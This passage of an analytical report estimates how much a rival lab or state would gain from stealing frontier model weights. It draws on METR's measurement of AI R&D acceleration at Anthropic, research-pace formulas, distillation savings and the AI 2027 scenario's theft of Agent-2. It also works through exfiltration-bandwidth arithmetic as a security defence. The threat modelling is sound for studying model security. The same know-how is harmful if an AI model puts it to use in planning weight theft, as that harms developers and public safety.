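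The argument is weaker against a thief that is building a successor. It has far fewer researchers than a developer has customers, so it can concentrate its chips on them. Ord also describes how a laboratory could use a lot of inference to produce excellent training data, then train the next model on it. The thief would need to do that inference only once, because the successor keeps what it learns from the data. Inference is also easier than training to spread over several smaller sites, so a thief could run the stolen model in data centres that are no use for large training runs.

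Ord wrote when developers were reportedly struggling to get much out of larger pretraining runs, and presented the flat training cost as a scenario to explore. The argument that a thief needs a lot of chips to get the full benefit still seems right. But a large laboratory has those chips, so the argument is less convincing as a reason not to worry about one stealing a model.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

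The estimates so far depend on code counts and a rule of thumb. METR has since tried to measure how fast a developer's models are improving, using internal data from Anthropic.

METR worked on its estimate from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work, which occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

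*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in speed. The newer, unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

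METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compares how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
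| With every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty varies could together move the result further than the interval suggests. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

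Bot Mutiny offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean that the true acceleration is smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which wouldn't necessarily mean that the true acceleration is smaller.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration (see also Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes were more important in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

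In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds it striking how close this is to the formula's tenfold figure. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people have badly misjudged their own speed-ups before.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals by saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, some of Anthropic's speed comes from know-how that a rival could copy, most of which a thief would not find in the weights.

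METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August report said about acceleration. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

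METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer's public figures may therefore be both out of date and rounded down, which matters to anyone estimating what a theft would be worth.

### What the measurement implies for a thief

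A thief would get only the part of the acceleration that comes from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in speed from 1 to 1.9, it alone made Anthropic's progress 1.72 times as fast. Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas give about 1.5 from the code figures for spring 2026. Anthropic's models improved between spring and October, so the two estimates agree about as well as could be expected.

This partly supports the formulas, though it is not a strict test. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, and had guessed in spring that Anthropic's staff were working about 1.55 times as fast. The measurement is closer to Kwa's reading of the code figures than to that guess.

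The table uses the measured figures for overall progress and again shows how long the thief's twelve months would take. It assumes the thief gets as much from the model as Anthropic does and needs no extra chips to run it.

| Measured acceleration | Part due to AI | Thief's existing labour speed-up | The twelve months take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.5 | 8.1 months |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.83 | 10.6 months |
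| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 10.6 months |

The second row is for a rival whose tools in October were as good as Anthropic's had been in spring. That rival saves about six weeks. The three-month lag on the broad index suggests that the best-equipped rivals may be close to that level.

METR's measure also covers tasks with clear answers. A thief's engineers would benefit from progress on those tasks, but such progress doesn't guarantee that models' judgement about which experiments to run has improved at the same rate.

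### Can labour replace chips?

In Greenblatt's formula, labour can substitute for computing power without limit, so researchers who work fast enough can reach any pace of progress with the same chips. Many economists doubt this, because an idea is of little use until someone has tested it, and testing takes chips. If the two inputs can't replace each other, a thief who gains a brilliant AI researcher but no extra chips will soon have more ideas than they can test.

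A more general formula can represent either view:

research pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each input is of limited use without the other when ρ is negative, while one can largely replace the other when ρ is positive. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. The table gives an example of each case, with computing power fixed.

| How easily labour replaces chips | Pace with labour 2.83 times as fast | Pace with labour 100 times as fast | The thief's twelve months take |
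|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (ρ = −1) | 1.55 times | 2.2 times | 9.5 months |
| Greenblatt's formula (ρ near 0) | 1.77 times | 12.6 times | 8.5 months |
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 1.89 times | 35 times | 8 months |

The dispute matters much less for a theft today than for forecasts of what happens once AI does nearly all the research. If a model makes researchers about three times as fast, the date when the thief would have the next model changes by six weeks depending on who is right. If it makes them a hundred times as fast, research would go at either twice or 35 times its old pace.

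The data have not settled how well labour can replace chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from figures on staff and computing power at leading AI companies. With their first method, they found that labour replaces chips easily. With their second, they measured computing power relative to the size of a frontier training run, on the assumption that the important experiments must grow along with the models, and found that labour hardly replaces chips at all. Neither result is very firm, because the data cover so few companies and years.

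Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued that such bottlenecks are less severe than they seem, because researchers can learn a lot from small experiments and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Davidson (2026), who works at Forethought, thinks METR's result now rules out the strongest bottleneck views (*Updates from METR report*). Progress roughly doubled even though labour accelerated and computing power did not. On the first row of the table, a 1.72-fold rise in overall progress from AI would require researchers to work about 18 times as fast, which is more than even the emoji polls suggest.

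Davidson concedes that computing power could still become a bottleneck somewhat later, and says this was always the most plausible version of the objection. Some methods may also work only at very large scale, so nobody can discover them with small experiments. This would hurt a thief with few chips more than it would hurt the developer.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training runs, but the computing power used for experiments may have accelerated. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

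With Greenblatt's exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in research if labour and experimental computing power grow by the same factor. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. AI's labour would then have made Anthropic's progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and a thief with a baseline of 1.5 would need about 10 months instead of 8.1.

This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do and doesn't establish what it did. If Tadepalli is right, though, most thieves would gain less from the model than Anthropic does. Anthropic could buy more chips to test its faster researchers' ideas, while a rival that can't buy enough advanced chips would get the extra labour but couldn't run the extra experiments.

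Which version of the formula is right also matters more when chips are scarce. In Greenblatt's version, the theft speeds up a thief by the same proportion however many chips it has, as long as running the stolen model takes little computing power. If labour can't easily substitute for chips, a thief that already has too few chips for its researchers gains less from making those researchers faster. Halving the thief's computing power in the first row of the table raises the figure from 9.5 months to 10.4.

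### Counting data and grading as saved chips

Training data from a stolen model doesn't fit well into any of these formulas, because it is neither labour nor experiments. A thief can generate a dataset in a few days, and the dataset improves the successor without making anyone work faster. Grading doesn't fit well either, because a better grader makes each step of reinforcement learning more useful without speeding up the researchers.

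A better way to measure such gains is by how much training compute they save. Cotra describes a model's capability as the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use that power. If better data let a thief reach the same result with half the training compute, that counts as a multiplier of 2.

As with labour, the multiplier has to be measured against what the rival could do without the stolen model. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation could cut a rival's computing needs several-fold, but a rival can get most of that saving from models it rents or downloads. Suppose distilling from those models already cuts its computing needs by a factor of 3, and a stolen model would raise that factor to 3.6. The theft's multiplier is then 3.6/3, or 1.2.

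To convert a multiplier into months saved, the thief needs to know how fast its training would have improved anyway. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so a multiplier of m saves 12 × log(m)/log(9) months.

| Extra saving from the theft | Time saved at 9-fold growth a year | Time saved at 4-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1 month | 1.6 months |
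| 1.5 times | 2.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 9.5 months |

The same training data save more time for a laboratory whose computing power is growing slowly, because it would have needed longer to get the same improvement by adding chips. A rival that can't expand its clusters could therefore gain more from using a stolen model to generate training data than from using it to do engineering work, at least if the stolen model produces far better data than the models the rival can rent.

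The two kinds of gain can be combined by subtracting the saved months from the total and dividing the remainder by the research speed-up. With an extra saving of 1.2, twelve months of progress become 11, and a research speed-up of 1.42 cuts those to about 7.8. This slightly overstates the gain if the thief's researchers would have spent some of the year making similar data, because the formula then counts that work twice.

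Nobody has measured the extra multiplier for a stolen frontier model, so the 1.2 is only an illustration. The multiplier would also vary a lot by ability, as Epoch AI's figures for distillation did. The extra saving would probably be close to nothing for rephrased web text, but it could be large for hard problems that open-weight models almost never solve.

Some gains from grading can't be expressed this way. When a weak grader makes a model worse late in training, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, more chips only take the model further past its peak. If the stolen model is the only adequate grader for some kind of work, it saves the time the thief would have needed to build or rent another one.

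## Does the speed-up last over several generations?

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief trains it further, while the developer keeps improving its own models. So far we have considered only the months saved on the next successor. Later successors may or may not also arrive sooner.

A stolen model can become outdated quickly. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, charts that Anthropic published in early December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A thief who took the August model might have had Anthropic's best model for about a month.

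Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, thinks how much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on what the thief wants. For someone planning an attack, a model that is dangerous today is still dangerous after the developer has built a better one. Ageing matters more in a contest between countries to have the best models, but Nevo thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Nevo said this when GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were the obvious examples of frontier models. "Years" now seems too long for a laboratory that can already download models less than a year behind the frontier, though it could be right for a government starting from nothing.

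### A worked example

The example below measures progress in months at the pace before AI help, so a laboratory with a pace of 1.5 makes 1.5 months of progress each calendar month. All four inputs are assumptions, though the paces are in the range of the earlier estimates for overall progress.

- The thief's own best model is 9 months behind the stolen one.
- The thief's pace is 1.25 without the theft.
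- Its pace is 1.5 with the stolen model's help.
- The developer's pace is 1.9.

| | With the theft | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the thief's own model matches the stolen one | 9/1.5 = 6.0 months | 9/1.25 = 7.2 months |
| How far behind the developer the thief then is | 6.0 × 1.9 = 11.4 months | 7.2 × 1.9 = 13.7 months |

The theft speeds up the thief's progress, but the developer still progresses faster. The thief therefore keeps falling behind, though more slowly than it would have without the theft.

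The two gaps in the table are for different dates. By the time the thief would have matched the stolen model without the theft, it has already worked on the next model for 1.2 months, making 1.5 months of progress per month. That is 1.8 months of progress, so on that date it is 11.9 months behind instead of 13.7.

This calculation counts only research labour. The stolen model can also write training data and grade answers, and distilling it could shorten the catch-up considerably. If that saved two of the nine months, the thief would match the stolen model after 4.7 months (7/1.5) and would then be 8.9 months behind.

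A thief could instead skip the catch-up and build directly on the stolen weights. If it could improve them at a pace of 1.5 from the first day, it would be only 2.4 months behind after half a year. This is probably too optimistic, because the thief doesn't have the developer's training data, code or record of experiments, and its researchers would be working on a model they did not design. It would also need to pretrain a new model at some point, and then most of the missing knowledge would matter again.

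### When the head start fades, persists or grows

Once the thief's own model is as good as the stolen one, the copy is of little further use. But the thief now has an equally good model that it built itself and knows how to improve, and it uses this model to help build the next one.

In the simplest case, a laboratory's pace depends only on how good its best model is. The thief then reaches each later level of ability 1.2 months earlier than it would have without the theft, however many generations follow. The gain in ability grows if research keeps speeding up, because 1.2 calendar months produce 1.8 months of progress at a pace of 1.5 and 3.6 months at a pace of 3.

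The head start shrinks if the rival could soon have got similar help elsewhere. For example, anyone might be able to rent or download an equally good model three months after the theft. Without the theft, the rival would make 3.75 months of progress in those three months. The remaining 5.25 months of progress would take another 3.5 months at a pace of 1.5 months of progress per month. The rival would therefore match the stolen model after 6.5 months, and the theft would have saved it only two weeks.

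The thief's lead also shrinks if its supply of chips is growing quickly. If new chips alone doubled the thief's pace over the following year, its lead of 1.8 months of progress would take only 0.6 months to make up. A laboratory that mostly copies the leaders' published methods will tend to end up the same distance behind them whether or not it once had a head start.

Unless there is a second theft, the head start grows in calendar time only if the better successor brings the thief something it would not otherwise have had, such as government money, more chips or paying customers.

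The head start would matter most if the leading laboratories slowed down on purpose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures. If the developer in the example stopped 7.2 months after the theft, the thief would catch up after another 7.9 months, or 9.1 if it had stolen nothing. The theft would therefore reduce how long the developer could pause without losing its lead.

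### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known attempt to follow a theft through several generations is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario about a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that much of it is guesswork, and a story cannot be evidence that a theft would turn out this way. But to write it, they had to put numbers on things that most writing about stolen weights leaves vague.

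In the scenario, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. If China stole the weights, its research would speed up by nearly as much. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power at this point, much of it in older or smuggled chips, and DeepCent is about six months behind.

China's intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They could take Agent-1 now, but they wait for a better model, at the risk of no longer being able to steal it. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples its algorithmic progress, and decides not to release it. China steals Agent-2 in February.

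Waiting for Agent-2 could make sense, based on a rough calculation. Suppose China had stolen Agent-1 in July 2026 and got the full 50% speed-up. Over the next seven months, it would have made 3.5 extra months of algorithmic progress. Agent-2 adds two extra months of progress every month, compared with half a month for Agent-1, so China would catch up to where Agent-1 would have taken it in a little over two months. This calculation leaves out any help from DeepCent's own models and assumes that the later theft succeeds. By January, the newest versions of Agent-1 had doubled OpenBrain's pace, but a copy stolen in July would not have included those improvements.

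After the theft, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power. Its chips are worse on average and come from several makers, which makes its training code slower and more likely to fail. Fixing this takes a lot of routine engineering and testing, so DeepCent gives the job to Agent-2. Within a month or so, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

DeepCent still moves at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. By August 2027 it is two months behind. Its models multiply its research progress by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain's.

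That tenfold speed-up is much larger than the one Agent-2 gave OpenBrain in January. By then, DeepCent has trained the stolen model further and received the design of Agent-3 from a spy. A good part of its later speed therefore comes from its own work and from stolen secrets, and the scenario doesn't show how it would have done with the weights alone. When progress is 25 times faster than before, a two-month lag also amounts to about four years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

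In calendar time, DeepCent still does better than the thief in the worked example. Six months after the theft, DeepCent is two months behind, while the thief has only just matched a model the developer had six months earlier. One reason is that DeepCent builds on the stolen weights instead of first catching up with them.

### Why only one theft?

After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, and copying it out would now take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect a large operation in advance.

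Kokotajlo and colleagues considered having China steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and later said it was a toss-up. They settled on one theft partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second slower and harder, and partly because China stays only two or three months behind through 2027, so it would gain little for the effort.

One reader called this naive, arguing that a determined state with people inside the company would get the weights more than once, or could distil the models from their outputs. A researcher who had commented on the scenario before publication now similarly guesses that China would have stolen again, taking the later reinforcement learning and probably the full weights too. The researcher's reasons are that models have become smaller than the scenario assumed and that distillation can compress what they have learned.

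This defence depends heavily on the model's size. At about 1.3 megabytes per second, moving 10 terabytes takes three months, but a 1-terabyte model would take only nine days.

The computing power used for training has also diverged from the scenario. OpenBrain trains its late-2025 model with 10^27 operations, but Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 each, in many cases far less, according to 机器之心. If frontier models need that little computing power, a thief with few chips can carry out a successor's final training run more easily than DeepCent could. But McCandlish's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, which also need chips.

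Kokotajlo and colleagues also assumed that each side's attempts to sabotage the other would roughly cancel out, though they were quite unsure of this. If data centres are easier to attack than to defend, a thief might lose more to retaliation, once the theft was discovered, than it gained from the model.

### How the forecasts have moved

The team behind the AI 2027 scenario has revised its views several times, in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

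*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

The largest change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They think China could then probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the weights.

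Their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a fast pace by November, even in their most aggressive forecast. This could mean that events are moving faster than even the bold forecasters expected, or that the model was not very good, and both readings seem fair. One month's evidence moved these forecasts by a year or more, so it would be unwise to plan around any particular date in them.

### Has the lag grown?

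If leaders have accelerated and followers have not, followers should be falling further behind. Open-weight models provide a rough test of this, since most of the best ones come from laboratories that trail the frontier.

The lag doesn't start to grow until a few months after the leaders speed up. Until then, followers are still working through levels that the leaders passed at their old pace.

METR dates the change at Anthropic to October 2025. The table assumes a lag of four months at that point and shows the resulting lag in December 2026. The 1.4 in the third row is the figure METR got when it included every developer's models.

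| Leaders' pace | Followers' pace | Lag after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 | 8.7 months |
| 1.9 | 1.25 | 6.9 months |
| 1.4 | 1.25 | 4.4 months |
| 1.9 | 1.78 | 3.0 months |

On broad indices of public benchmarks, the lag has not grown. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged about four months in the first part of 2026, and Raschka estimated about three months in December. The two estimates use different indices, so the drop from four months to three is weak evidence that the lag shrank. But neither estimate is close to the seven to nine months in the first two rows.

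Followers may have accelerated nearly as much as the leaders, as in the last row. This is plausible because they rent the leaders' coding agents, copy their published methods and, according to the American agencies, distil their models. If so, 1.25 is too low a baseline for the best Chinese laboratories, and a theft would save them less than the worked example suggests. The third row is also close to the data. If the whole frontier has sped up only 1.4-fold, the expected growth is too small to detect in such rough estimates.

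The evidence on hacking ability points slightly the other way, because Epoch AI's October estimate is at the top of the range AISI gave in July, though the two used different tests. The lag on private benchmarks is longer, but there is no comparable estimate from a year or two ago to show whether it has changed.

Public lags also leave out unreleased models. Kokotajlo and colleagues made this point about DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's comparable o1. They thought the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 for a few months before it launched o1. Anthropic alone has three unreleased models, so the true lag could now be growing while the public lag stays flat.

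The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays steady. A four-month lag at the old pace is four months of progress, but a three-month lag at 1.9 times that pace is equivalent to 5.7 months of progress at the old pace. A thief would care about the lag measured in progress, since it is closer to how much better the stolen model is than the thief's own.

### Is the leaders' pace still rising?

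The newest evidence on the leaders' pace is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki published in November. The loss is lower when a model gives more probability to what actually comes next in text it has not seen before. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss, which covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit.

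overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. If the new rate holds, a snapshot taken at 0.76 would be badly out of date before most thieves had finished a successor.

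The sevenfold figure does not mean that AI progress would be seven times faster. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models improved greatly in that time through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the loss does not capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

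Broader capability measures do not show the same break. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that this might be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They offered this only as a hypothesis, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

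The drop may also have a more mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described one model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steep line mostly reflects OpenAI clearing a backlog, and it should flatten. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is correct, but considers it the one that any alternative has to improve on.

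Anthropic's acceleration has a similar alternative explanation. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed about a year later. The frontier's overall rate of progress did not double twice, so the second doubling may only reflect Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later.

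Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some evidence of a single change of speed rather than a continuing acceleration. Three of its four measures had accelerated by April, and the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, and the analysis predates most of the models that METR saw at Anthropic. The three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration.

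How much a thief gains from stolen weights depends on why the leaders sped up. If the cause was a training method, the thief needs that method, which it mostly can't read from the weights. Once it has the method, it gets the same one-time gain whether or not it stole a model. If the leaders sped up because their models do more of the research, the thief gets part of the acceleration with the weights, and each successor should add to it. If, as METR believes, AI became the main cause only after late 2025, nostalgebraist could be right about what started the acceleration but wrong about what sustains it.

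Forecasters disagree just as much about what comes next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. Pachocki also thinks that similarly rapid advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

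The researcher Ege Erdil is much less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

If Erdil is right, a thief who steals a model in 2027 would probably have more than a decade of model generations still to build, and its chips and researchers would matter far more than a few weeks' head start. On Patel's timeline, the stolen model might be only one or two generations away from a model that can do the research itself, and those few weeks could be worth many months of progress.
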